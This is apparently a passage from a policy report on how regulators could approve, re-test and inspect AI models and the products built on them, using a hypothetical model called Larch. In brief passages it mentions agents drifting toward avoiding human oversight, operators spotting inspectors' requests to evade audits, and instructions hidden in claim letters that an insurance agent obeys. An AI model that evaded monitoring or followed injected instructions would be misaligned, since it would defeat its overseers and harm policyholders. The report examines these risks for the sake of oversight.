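The test of purpose works for Larch Claims, which has a definite job. It doesn't work for Larch itself because a general-purpose model has no intended purpose, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that an agent's purpose can be hard to identify too, and warns that a system can move into a higher risk category when someone uses it in a new field.

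California's SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it doesn't define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their risk frameworks how they apply it. Two developers could therefore make the same change and only one report it. This is acceptable in a disclosure law, but under a licensing law the same freedom would let developers decide for themselves when they needed a new approval.

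### Measuring behaviour

In their study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing a model's behaviour before and after a change. Evaluators could compare its scores across a range of abilities, or its answers to individual questions. Comparing answers is more sensitive. Two versions that each get 900 of 1,000 questions right have the same score, but if they miss entirely different questions, one is right and the other wrong on 200 questions. Under a behavioural test, a developer could move the model to new hardware without a new approval if its behaviour stayed the same.

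Because so much testing is expensive, Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest running experiments to see how well cheaper indicators, such as the fine-tuning method or the amount of data, predict a change in behaviour. The one-third rule is such an indicator, but the Commission bases it on an expectation rather than on experiments of this kind. The study leaves the question of how much change should make a model new to law and policy.

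Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, show what a numerical rule could look like. Let B(Mₜ) be some measured behaviour of version t of a model, and ε the largest change that doesn't matter. The behaviour has shifted if

|B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)| > ε.

In their invented example, a medical model tells people with urgent symptoms to call for help 90% of the time. After someone changes the prompt to make the model reason step by step, the figure drops to 20%. With the threshold ε set at 10 percentage points, this counts as a shift, even though the weights are the same and nobody has used any training compute.

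This formula compares each version only with the one before it, so a licence holder could change a model substantially through a series of small updates. Eight updates that each lowered the rate by nine points would take it from 90% to 18% without any of them counting as a shift. A regulator would also need to compare every version with the one it originally approved.

The threshold can't be too small, or chance will set it off. Suppose each version answers a separate random sample of 500 prompts and gives the right advice 90% of the time. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of

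√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. With ε at two points, nearly three in ten harmless updates would look like shifts. Larger samples reduce this problem, but no sample size helps with behaviour that nobody thought to test. An insurer's test questions probably wouldn't reveal a preference for pandas.

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, ranks modifications by type, so a company can classify a change without running any tests. Prompts rank lowest, followed by settings such as temperature, retrieval from the company's own documents, and custom assistants that combine prompts with retrieval. Fine-tuning comes next, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, ranks highest.

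The scale measures how extensively a company has customised a model, not how dangerous the result is. In one of their examples, an industrial maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual and puts workers in danger, although retrieval is low on the scale. They also cite research in which redundant words in a prompt made the output significantly worse. Their proposed legal test combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check for risks that the change introduces or increases.

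Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping a copy of the unmodified model. If Larch Claims gave a customer harmful advice, testers could ask the original Larch the same question. A harmless answer would suggest that the fault was in the insurer's adapter, prompt or documents, and that the developer's approval could stand.

### Is it still the same system?

Ferrario argues that an updated AI system is still the same system if it has the same function, "trustworthiness profile" and trustworthiness level as before, regardless of which parts have changed. The profile lists the requirements for working properly, such as accuracy and fairness, and the level summarises how well the system meets them at a given time.

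Ferrario's main example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak that mostly affects older people, the maker retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes the maker doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, so the maker insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. On Ferrario's account, unless the maker planned for these changes, the clinicians are probably right because the fairness constraints and explanations changed the profile.

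Ferrario divides the level into a few broad bands, or "plateaus", because almost any update would create a new system if the level had to stay exactly the same. Small movements within a band don't matter, but a drop from high to medium should make the regulator consider a new assessment. Combining the measures into a single level, like a car's safety rating, would also prevent false alarms when one measure dips briefly.

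However, a combined level can hide a serious loss. If an update made Larch Code much better at programming but more likely to reveal passwords, the programming gain might keep the model in the same band. Ferrario leaves the weighting of the measures to the people who design and assess each system, so a regulator could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each dangerous behaviour.

The same account can also be used to compare two copies of a product. The maker in Ferrario's example has licensed the triage software to twelve healthcare institutions, so if one copy causes harm, somebody has to decide whether to stop using the others too. The EU AI Act has no test for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems are the same. Ferrario would compare their purposes, profiles and current levels. If two insurers bought Larch Claims and each retrained it on its own letters, test results for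 one copy would apply to the other only if all three matched.

### Permission in advance

Planned changes aren't substantial modifications, so a provider can get them assessed before making them. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires the provider to set out the changes during the first assessment and describe them in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more detailed procedure called a predetermined change control plan. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) explain that the FDA can authorise the plan together with the device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and check them, and what results each new version must achieve. A change that follows the plan doesn't need a new application. If a new version fails,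 the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not use that version.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It was an early example of an authorisation that included a plan for future changes.

The insurer could propose a similar plan for Larch Claims, such as retraining its adapter every month on new letters with the same method and the same version of Larch. Before each release, it would run an agreed set of tests and compare the results with those of the approved version. If the new adapter generated promises of payments outside customers' policies more often than the plan allowed, the insurer would keep the old one. The plan would not cover letting Larch Claims approve payments by itself.

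Such a plan has to rely on tests after each change, because nobody can reliably predict a change's effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. *From Data to Behavior* describes a method for predicting such shifts before training. For the panda preference, the method predicted 23.2%, far below the actual 63.4%. It was still useful as a warning, and on the two smaller models it took less than 12 minutes, while the tuning itself took about half an hour to two hours.

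Plans also work better for narrow products than for broad ones. A manufacturer can list the likely changes to heart-imaging software. But Ferrario considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate every permissible change to a high-risk AI system, especially one based on generative AI, whose intended use is often vague.

Even a change that follows the plan can cause problems if the people who supervise the product don't know about it. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update opacity", which occurs when expert users can't explain why the same input now produces a different output. An employee who checks the payments that Larch Claims proposes will learn over time which ones need a closer look, and after an update that experience can mislead them. Reporting every update would make the important ones easy to miss, so Ferrario and Hatherley would tell users when a change passes a set threshold,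 even if the system still meets the terms of its assessment.

### Agents that change as they work

An agent with a memory can behave differently in June than in January without anyone editing it, but a change plan assumes that somebody changes the product on a particular day.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases under EU law. In the first, an agent chooses tools from a documented list or learns from the current conversation, which isn't a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. In the second, an agent updates its own weights as people use it, which could be a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it. The third, which they consider the hardest, is unforeseen drift. For example, an agent might build up memories across sessions, combine its tools in new ways or develop methods of avoiding human oversight.

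This kind of drift doesn't fit the EU's general rules on products. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on those rules, a software change creates a new product only if it meets three conditions:

- It alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate.
- It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

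Nannini and colleagues argue that this test suits separate updates and patches. An agent's memory, however, grows continuously, and if the agent never stops running, it is unclear when anyone has made the modified version "available".

They recommend that providers save versions of the agent's state as well as its software. At set intervals, the provider would record the agent's tools, memory and rules, and compare its behaviour with the results of the original assessment. These records would help testers distinguish drift from chance. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one strange decision by Larch Claims is weak evidence of drift. But testers could run the same 500 claims several times each with the approved memory and the current one. If everything else was the same, a consistent difference in the decisions would come from the memory.

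Nannini and colleagues conclude that a company can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if it can't trace the agent's drift, because it can't show that the agent still meets the Act's requirements. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives providers until at least December 2027 to solve this. For some products, limiting memory would be simpler than tracing drift. If Larch Claims deleted its notes whenever a claim closed, no change caused by those notes could last beyond that claim, though the insurer would lose some useful information.

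### Approving a training recipe

An insurer that retrains its adapter every month might prefer the regulator to approve the training method once. Choi and colleagues call this method a "recipe", which includes the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and rules about what may vary at random. Each training run produces a "checkpoint", a particular set of weights. Approving a recipe would cover every checkpoint it might produce, whereas approving weights covers only one.

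Checkpoints trained from the same recipe can differ a great deal. Choi and colleagues trained nine language models to detect false answers, using four sizes of training set. They ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. A run failed if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70 (guessing would score 0.50). One recipe averaged 0.884, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, several of them scoring close to chance. Of the 27 recipes that averaged above 0.70, 15 failed in more than a tenth of their runs.

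To approve a recipe, a regulator would have to decide what failure rate to accept. It could then calculate the number of runs needed in the same way as the number of test attacks on a filter. If no run fails, 22 runs give 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, 59 give 95% confidence that it is below 5%, and 459 give 99% confidence that it is below 1%. If any runs fail, more are needed.

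Repeated training runs are practical for small models and adapters. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, 59 runs took less than seven minutes for BERT-base, a small older model, and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B. They aren't realistic for fully training a frontier model. If one run costs $150 million, 22 runs would cost $3.3 billion.

A recipe approval would also not cover retraining on new data, because new training data make a new recipe. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on the original question-answering data, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data and in five of 29 on summaries. Those were new tasks, so another month of insurance letters would probably make less difference, but the insurer would still have to show this, for example by repeating the test on letters from several past months.

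The failure rate also depends on what counts as failure. A recipe that reliably produces accurate adapters might also reliably produce adapters that reveal customers' records. Choi and colleagues don't intend their method to replace checks on individual models. The insurer could use the method to show that the recipe seldom fails, which would support a change plan, and still test each month's adapter before release.

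### Eight changes to Larch

How often a company has to return to the regulator depends on which artifact the approval covers. The table shows which of eight changes would need a new approval under each of the three candidates, assuming the regulator has already agreed to a list of trivial edits and a set of standard tests.

"Outside" means the approval doesn't cover the part that changes, so the change needs no permission. "Record" means the company only has to log the change. "Retest" means the company can make the change if the new version passes the agreed tests.

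| Change | Weights | Weights with system prompt and safeguards | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in Larch Chat's system prompt | Outside | Record | Record |
| Rewrite its instructions on self-harm | Outside | Retest | Retest |
| Let the cybersecurity filter allow a type of request it used to block | Outside | New approval | New approval |
| Store Larch's weights at lower numerical precision | Retest | Retest | Retest |
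| Retrain the adapter in Larch Claims | New approval, or retest under a plan | New approval, or retest under a plan | New approval, or retest under a plan |
| Give Larch Code an email tool | Outside | Outside | New approval |
| Let Larch Claims collect more notes during a long claim | Outside | Outside | Record and monitor |
| Use Larch Claims to set life insurance prices | Outside | Outside | New approval |

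An approval of the weights would require action for only two of the eight changes, but it would miss the weaker filter, the email tool and the use in pricing. The use in pricing needs no new files or training, and Larch might answer every standard test question as before, yet this use would make Larch Claims a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Of the tests discussed here, only a test based on purpose would reliably catch this change.

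Rounding a model's weights to lower precision changes its files, though its behaviour might hardly change. A regulator that compared file fingerprints would treat the rounded version as a new model, while the Commission would count it as the same model if the developer did the rounding. A retest is a reasonable compromise, since EASA's concern about converting models for aircraft computers applies here too.

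Changes to filters are harder to classify than they appear in the table. Retraining a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, can reduce false alarms, increase the number of dangerous requests that get through, or do both. A regulator could accept a retest instead of a new approval when the developer is trying to apply the existing rules more accurately, as long as the rate of successful attacks stays within the agreed limit. It could reserve new approvals for changes to the rules themselves, such as allowing a type of request that the filter used to block.

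The retests would also have to cover changes in combination. If the developer lowers the precision of Larch's weights in March and rewrites the instructions on self-harm in April, the April test has to use the lower-precision weights.

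## How can an inspector check that the approved system is the one running?

A retest is only useful if customers get the version that passed. Suppose the regulator approved Larch and kept a hash of its weight files, and a year later an inspector wants to check whether the developer still runs the same weights. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hash of the developer's files matches the regulator's, the inspector can treat the files as identical.

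A matching hash covers only the file that the inspector hashed. The servers might have loaded another file, or loaded this one with an adapter on top. Converting the file to another storage format also changes the hash, even if every weight stays the same. A server can run exactly the right weights and still give customers a worse product.

### Identical weights, different behaviour

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The company found three separate faults in the infrastructure that served the models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. One fault kept the software from picking the most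 likely tokens. Users also saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious syntax errors in code. An inspector could not have detected these faults by hashing the weight files, because they were in the software and servers that ran the models.

Serving software can change a model's results even when nothing is broken. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five serving programs and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts, settings and type of chip. The largest gap was on a test of school mathematics, where a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in the reference implementation and 61.9% in a program called Ollama. The two gave different answers to 27% of the questions. The three largest gaps all involved Ollama, and the other 17 were below six points. But the choice of program also changed the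 success rate of jailbreaks on the DeepSeek model by 8.9 percentage points, which could decide whether a product met a safety limit.

Part of this variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A busy server groups requests differently from a quiet one, which can change the order of its additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, although the software always picked the model's highest-scoring token.

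Companies also reduce precision on purpose, because 4-bit weights take about a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights. Some serving software can do this while loading the model, so the file on disk and its hash stay the same. Hosts of the same open-weight model can therefore differ substantially. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts of Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools.

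The software around a model can cause similar problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, blames a decline in the company's coding product on three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
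- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

None of these changes affected the API, so an inspector who tested the models there would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first either. The company has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code, and an inspector would need to test that build too.

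### Comparing a live service with a reference copy

An inspector can also send questions to the service and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, made this a formal statistical test. Let P be the distribution of answers from the trusted copy and Q the distribution from the live service. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for the chosen prompts. The test scores the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token, and then estimates

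E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are answers from the trusted copy and q and q′ are answers from the service. If the two distributions are the same, the result should be close to zero. A large value means that answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for alterations such as compressed weights, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (connections through which customers use a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave different distributions of answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

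A difference doesn't prove that a host has swapped the model, since honest hosts also choose their own temperatures, default prompts and other settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. They calculate how surprising each answer is to the model that the host claims to be running. For token t, let sₜ be −log of the probability that the model gave it, Hₜ the average value of sₜ that the model itself would produce, and σₜ² the variance. The score for an answer is

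z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

If the claimed model produced the answer, z will usually be near zero. The test adjusts the assumed temperature until the whole batch's z scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers ran the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 apparently honest endpoints. The table shows how often the test caught a simulated host that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of requests.

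| Model used for 10% of requests | Detected, short answers | Detected, longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The researchers were testing their own method, but its failures are informative. It was worst at detecting a neighbouring version of the same model, which a developer that breaks its licence is more likely to run than a competitor's model. Even when the version from the developer's platform answered a quarter of the requests, the test caught it in only 7% of audits with longer answers.

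When one host openly added its own system prompt, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. An inspector could therefore learn that something had changed, but would have to investigate further to tell whether it was the prompt or the weights. Models running at lower precision usually passed, partly because Mei and colleagues had included compressed weights among the legitimate configurations. A regulator that wanted lower precision to trigger a retest would have to exclude those configurations or use a more sensitive method.

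The method in *DiFR* is more sensitive because it replays the random choices. If the operator shares the random seed that its software uses to pick tokens, the inspector can feed the answer through a trusted copy of the model and check whether each token matches the one the copy would pick. More than 98% of tokens normally match. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. They typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect lower precision in the model's stored intermediate results. In one of their three models, small changes were harder to detect when the inspector's chips differed from the operator's.

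All these comparisons need the weights, so the developer of a closed model such as Larch would have to give the regulator access to them. Chauvin and colleagues avoid needing the weights by watching a model's output for changes over time. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They record 50 first tokens for each of five such prompts and later compare them with three new ones. They monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the host's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected customers from one Mistral model to another.

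At those endpoints' prices, monitoring each one hourly would cost about 52 cents a year. Where an API also returns token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) finds that one input token and one output token are enough to detect many small changes.

A baseline shows only that the service has changed since the first measurement, so the inspector would have to record the baseline while the regulator was testing the approved version.

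An operator could also recognise an inspector's requests and send them to the approved version, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran their engines differently. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could serve the correct model only at temperature zero, the easiest setting to check. The one-token prompts that Chauvin and colleagues use would stand out from normal traffic. Inspectors could make this cheating harder by buying access as ordinary customers and asking ordinary questions, as Mei and colleagues do.

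### Signatures and parts lists

Before comparing hashes, an inspector needs to know that the reference hash is genuine. A developer can show this with a digital signature. Larch's developer would sign the hashes of Larch's files with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The regulator could also sign the approved release, and serving software could load only files with that signature.

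A signature can cover any files, including a system prompt or a filter, but people mostly sign weights and code. The inspector has to trust that the owner of the signing key kept it secret and signed the right files. Withdrawing approval doesn't invalidate a signature, so if the regulator withdrew its approval of Larch, inspectors would also need a current list of withdrawn releases.

A software bill of materials, such as the one in the G7's guidance, can list the components of the whole deployed system. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, have fields for models and datasets. The list makes an inspection easier to plan, but the inspector has to trust the company that wrote it unless another check confirms the entries. For example, a list might correctly name a filter that an engineer has switched off. Signing the list would show who wrote it and whether anyone had edited it since, but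 not whether the filter was on.

### Attestation by the hardware

In principle, an operator could prove mathematically that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. For now, computing such a proof takes too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 23 days of preparation.

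Hardware attestation is much faster, but the inspector has to trust the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The inspector sends a new random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing the hashes and that number, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The inspector checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

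If the software also hashes the weights, system prompt and filters as it loads them, the report can cover the whole package that a developer serves. It can cover the scaffolding too, if that runs on a machine with the same feature. The inspector must trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the approved software. The report must also be tied to the connection that customers use, or the operator could show the inspector a machine running the approved system and send customers to a different one. According to InfoQ, Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, so an inspector might have to understand and trust several designs.

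*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase its secret keys. The second processor could confirm claims about what the chip was running. It could also enforce rules, such as allowing a model to run only with particular safeguards in place, so a regulator could use it to prevent breaches of the licence as well as detect them.

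The proposal depends on a design that outsiders can audit and a supply chain that all parties trust. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. In April 2025, they also noted that the security features on existing AI chips didn't yet support jobs spread across several chips, which large models require. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support them.

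### Software numbers in cars

Car regulators already have a way to connect an approval to software that changes after the sale. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, introduced an identifier called the RXSWIN ("RX Software Identification Number"), where X is the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, for example, so a car's R79SWIN identifies the software that matters for its steering approval.

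For each identifier, the manufacturer must keep a register entry listing the relevant software versions and the data needed to check their integrity, such as hashes. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic connection. If the car doesn't store the identifier, the manufacturer must tell the approval authority which software versions belong to which approvals.

Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects an approved system. If the update requires extending the approval or getting a new one, the RXSWIN changes. Otherwise the identifier stays the same and the manufacturer records the new software version in the register. Two cars with the same R79SWIN can therefore run slightly different code. This avoids amending the approval for every small correction, but the authority has to rely on the manufacturer to classify updates correctly. For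 this reason, the authority also assesses the manufacturer's process for managing updates and certifies it for no more than three years.

An AI regulator could use a similar identifier for a configuration record, a versioned list of every component and setting that an approval covers. A record for Larch Code might look like this:

| Part | What the record would contain | How an inspector could check it |
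|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of each file, and the precision in use | Attestation, or a replay with a trusted copy |
| Serving software | Program version, chip types, temperature and default reasoning effort | Attestation and a check of the live settings |
| System prompt | Hash of the complete text that reaches the model | Comparison with recorded inputs |
| Filters | Hash of each classifier, its threshold and what happens after a block | Attestation and a set of test attacks |
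| Tools and permissions | Each tool's version and what the agent may do with it | An attempt to exceed the limits |
| Memory | What the agent may store, where and for how long | A search for old notes at the start of a new task |

If the regulator approved only the weights, the record could stop after the first row. If it approved the weights with the system prompt and safeguards, the record would also cover the prompt, the filters and any serving settings the evidence depends on. If it approved the deployed system, the record would include all six rows.

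The comparison with cars is imperfect because an inspector can remove and examine a car's components but not those of a remote AI service. The service could send the approved identifier with every answer regardless of what it was running, so the inspector would still need attestation or tests to verify that identifier.

### Prompts, tools and memory that change during use

A configuration record can fix the rules for an agent's memory, but it can't list the contents in advance. The same is true of the documents that Larch Claims retrieves and the web pages that Larch Code reads. Attestation at start-up won't cover any of this material either, because it arrives later. For example, the bug in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so an inspector who started a new session would have missed it.

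Logs can fill part of this gap if they record what the model received. For each step, a useful log would contain the configuration identifier, the complete input, the random seed, the model's output, each tool call and its result, and any change to the memory. A log of Claude Code's inputs would have shown that earlier reasoning was missing. If Larch Claims gave a strange answer, an inspector could look up the notes it had at the time instead of its current ones.

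The inspector could also replay a random sample of logged steps with a trusted copy of the weights. If an unapproved configuration produced 1% of the logged steps, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The chance of detecting it would be lower, because a single short answer may not contain enough tokens to reveal a subtle change.

An operator might alter the log before an inspection. To make this detectable, the logging software can include the hash of each entry in the next one:

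hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where eₙ is the new entry and H is the hash function. Changing an old entry would change every later hash. If the operator sent the latest hash to the regulator each day, it couldn't rewrite the previous day's log without leaving a mismatch. Like the software that enforces an agent's limits, the logging software would have to run outside the agent's control.

The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log includes every request. The inspector can test for missing entries by using the product as a customer and later asking for the records of those sessions. If an outside tool's code is secret, the log can show that the tool's replies changed after a certain date, but the inspector would have to ask its owner why.

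Complete logs also create a privacy problem. Larch Claims' logs, for example, would contain policyholders' medical and financial details. The insurer could keep the entries itself and give the regulator only the hashes. When an inspector chose a sample, the insurer would disclose those entries, and the inspector could use the hashes to check whether the insurer had altered them. If the insurer had to delete a customer's data, it could erase the entry and keep its hash, but nobody could then replay that answer.

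## Can approval be divided between the model and the products built on it?

The insurer can log everything that Larch Claims reads and writes, but it didn't train Larch and knows little about what the model might do outside claims work. The developer has tested Larch at length but has never seen a claims file. A regulator could therefore divide the approval and make each company responsible for the part it can examine.

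The developer would hold a model certificate for Larch, valid within stated limits. A company that built on Larch would hold a system certificate for a class of systems, meaning products with the same purpose, tools and operating limits. The insurer's assistants for car claims and home claims could share a system certificate if they differed only in their wording and documents. Aviation regulators already approve engines separately from aircraft, and China has a lighter procedure for products that call a model that has already been filed. The EU has separate rules for models and systems, but nobody certifies the model, so a notified body examining a system has no model certificate to rely on.

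The insurer's adapter belongs to the model, but the developer never saw it. The simplest solution is for the insurer to hold a supplement to the model certificate. The insurer would repeat a sample of the developer's tests with the adapter in place, and could rely on the developer's remaining results only if the repeated tests gave much the same results as before.

### What the companies must tell each other

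The developer has to pass on its test results, the assumptions behind them, the uses it prohibits and the safeguards it requires. Let A be the conditions the developer assumed, G the conclusion its tests support under those conditions, C the conditions inside the insurer's product, and R the safety requirement on the whole product. The two certificates fit together if

A ⇒ G, C ⇒ A, and (G and C) ⇒ R.

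Suppose the developer tested Larch on tasks of up to 1 million tokens. Larch Claims stops at 200,000, so those tests cover its task lengths. Larch Code, the developer's own product, can use 5 million, so the developer needs more tests before it can rely on the same results for that product.

Because the evidence is statistical and the parts the insurer adds can change how Larch behaves, the insurer would have to test the finished product as well as compare documents.

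Assumptions are the hardest to pass on, because a developer may not notice that it has made them. If all its test prompts were typed messages, the results may not hold for scanned letters. Required safeguards are easier to state, especially as a level of performance, which lets the insurer use its own filter on its own servers. The regulator might withhold some test results, such as exactly how Larch could help with a biological weapon, and tell the insurer only how well the filter must work.

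Information also has to go back to the developer. If fraudsters hid instructions in claim letters and Larch Claims followed them, other products built on Larch might have the same weakness. The insurer should have to report this even if its own staff caught every false payment.

### A specimen data sheet

The data sheet below puts both certificates on one page. It is an illustration, and all the entries are invented.

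| Field | Larch: model certificate | Larch Claims: system certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Developer | Insurer |
| Weights | Hash of each file | The same files, plus the hash of the adapter |
| Precision | 16-bit, or 8-bit after a retest | 8-bit, retest passed |
| Conditions tested | Up to 1 million tokens per task, with browser and shell, filters on and off | Up to 200,000 tokens per task, on 500 past claims |
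| Required safeguards | Input and output filters for weapons and cyberattacks | The insurer's own versions of these filters, plus a check for other customers' data |
| Required performance | No success in 299 test attacks, and at most 0.5% of ordinary requests blocked | The same, with the adapter in place, and no other customer's data in 2,995 test replies |
| Permitted tools | Search, read-only databases and an isolated shell; a system certificate may add others | Claims database, and email to existing policyholders |
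| Operating limits | 1 million tokens per task and four agents, unless a system certificate covers more | 200,000 tokens per task, one agent, notes on the current claim only |
| Human control | Depends on the system | An employee approves every payment |
| Prohibited uses | Weapons work, cyberattacks, payments without human approval | Setting prices or assessing applicants for insurance |
| Changes to record | Corrections to the documentation | Spelling corrections in the prompt |
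| Changes to retest | Lower precision, filters retrained under the same rules | Monthly adapter under an agreed plan, new instructions on complaints |
| Changes needing new approval | Further training, looser filter rules | New tool or new purpose |

Email isn't on the model's list of tools, so the insurer had to justify it in its own application, which it did by limiting who can receive the messages. The insurer also had to show that its filters met the developer's performance figures, because it runs its own copy of Larch, so its requests never reach the developer's filters.

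The sheet is short enough for a buyer to read, but an inspector would still need the full configuration record.

### Several models and added tools

Many products choose between models, for instance by sending easy questions to a cheap one. The system certificate would have to name every model that might answer and the rule for choosing between them. An average over all requests isn't enough. Suppose 0.1% of attacks succeed against Larch and 5% against a cheaper model, which receives 5% of requests. The overall rate is

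0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%.

The product would meet a 1% limit, but an attacker who learned which requests go to the cheaper model would succeed 5% of the time. Each model therefore has to meet the limit for the requests it might receive.

Even that may not be enough if the models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has some. Together they could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone. Valid certificates for both models would not reveal that risk, so someone has to test the combination. The company that connects the models is the natural choice.

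Companies that use Larch through its API often add their own tools. If the tools were on Larch's permitted list and the product stayed within the other limits, the company could just register the product. A company that wanted to add a payment tool would need a system certificate. The developer could enforce this by asking for the certificate number before accepting requests that included such a tool.

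This check has a weakness, because the developer sees only the description of the tool that the customer sends to the model. A customer could describe a program for breaking into computers as a "network checker". The developer could watch for suspicious patterns of use, but the regulator would still need to inspect some customers directly. The developer would have no check on a company running downloaded weights.

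### When the regulator suspends the model certificate

Suspending Larch's certificate could stop a chat assistant, a coding agent and an insurer's claims desk on the same day. Suspension would be right if testers found a serious hidden fault in the weights, but most problems will be narrower. The regulator should identify which entry on the data sheet is no longer accurate, so that each company can tell whether its product depends on that entry.

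| Problem | Larch Chat | Larch Code | Larch Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault in the weights | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Bypass of the developer's cybersecurity filter | Stop until repaired | Stop until repaired | Continue if the insurer's own filter blocks it |
| Unreliable behaviour on tasks above 200,000 tokens | Continue with shorter tasks | Stop longer tasks | Continue |

Stopping a product can also cause harm, since policyholders may be waiting for money to repair their homes. The system certificate should therefore name a fallback, such as an earlier approved version or a team of employees. If the insurer hurriedly switched to another company's model instead, it would be running a product that nobody had tested.

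The developer can't switch off the insurer's copy of Larch, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act might not bind the insurer either. A system certificate would solve this, because the insurer would have its own duty to obey a suspension. The regulator would need a register of which systems depend on which models, so that it could notify all affected certificate holders at once.

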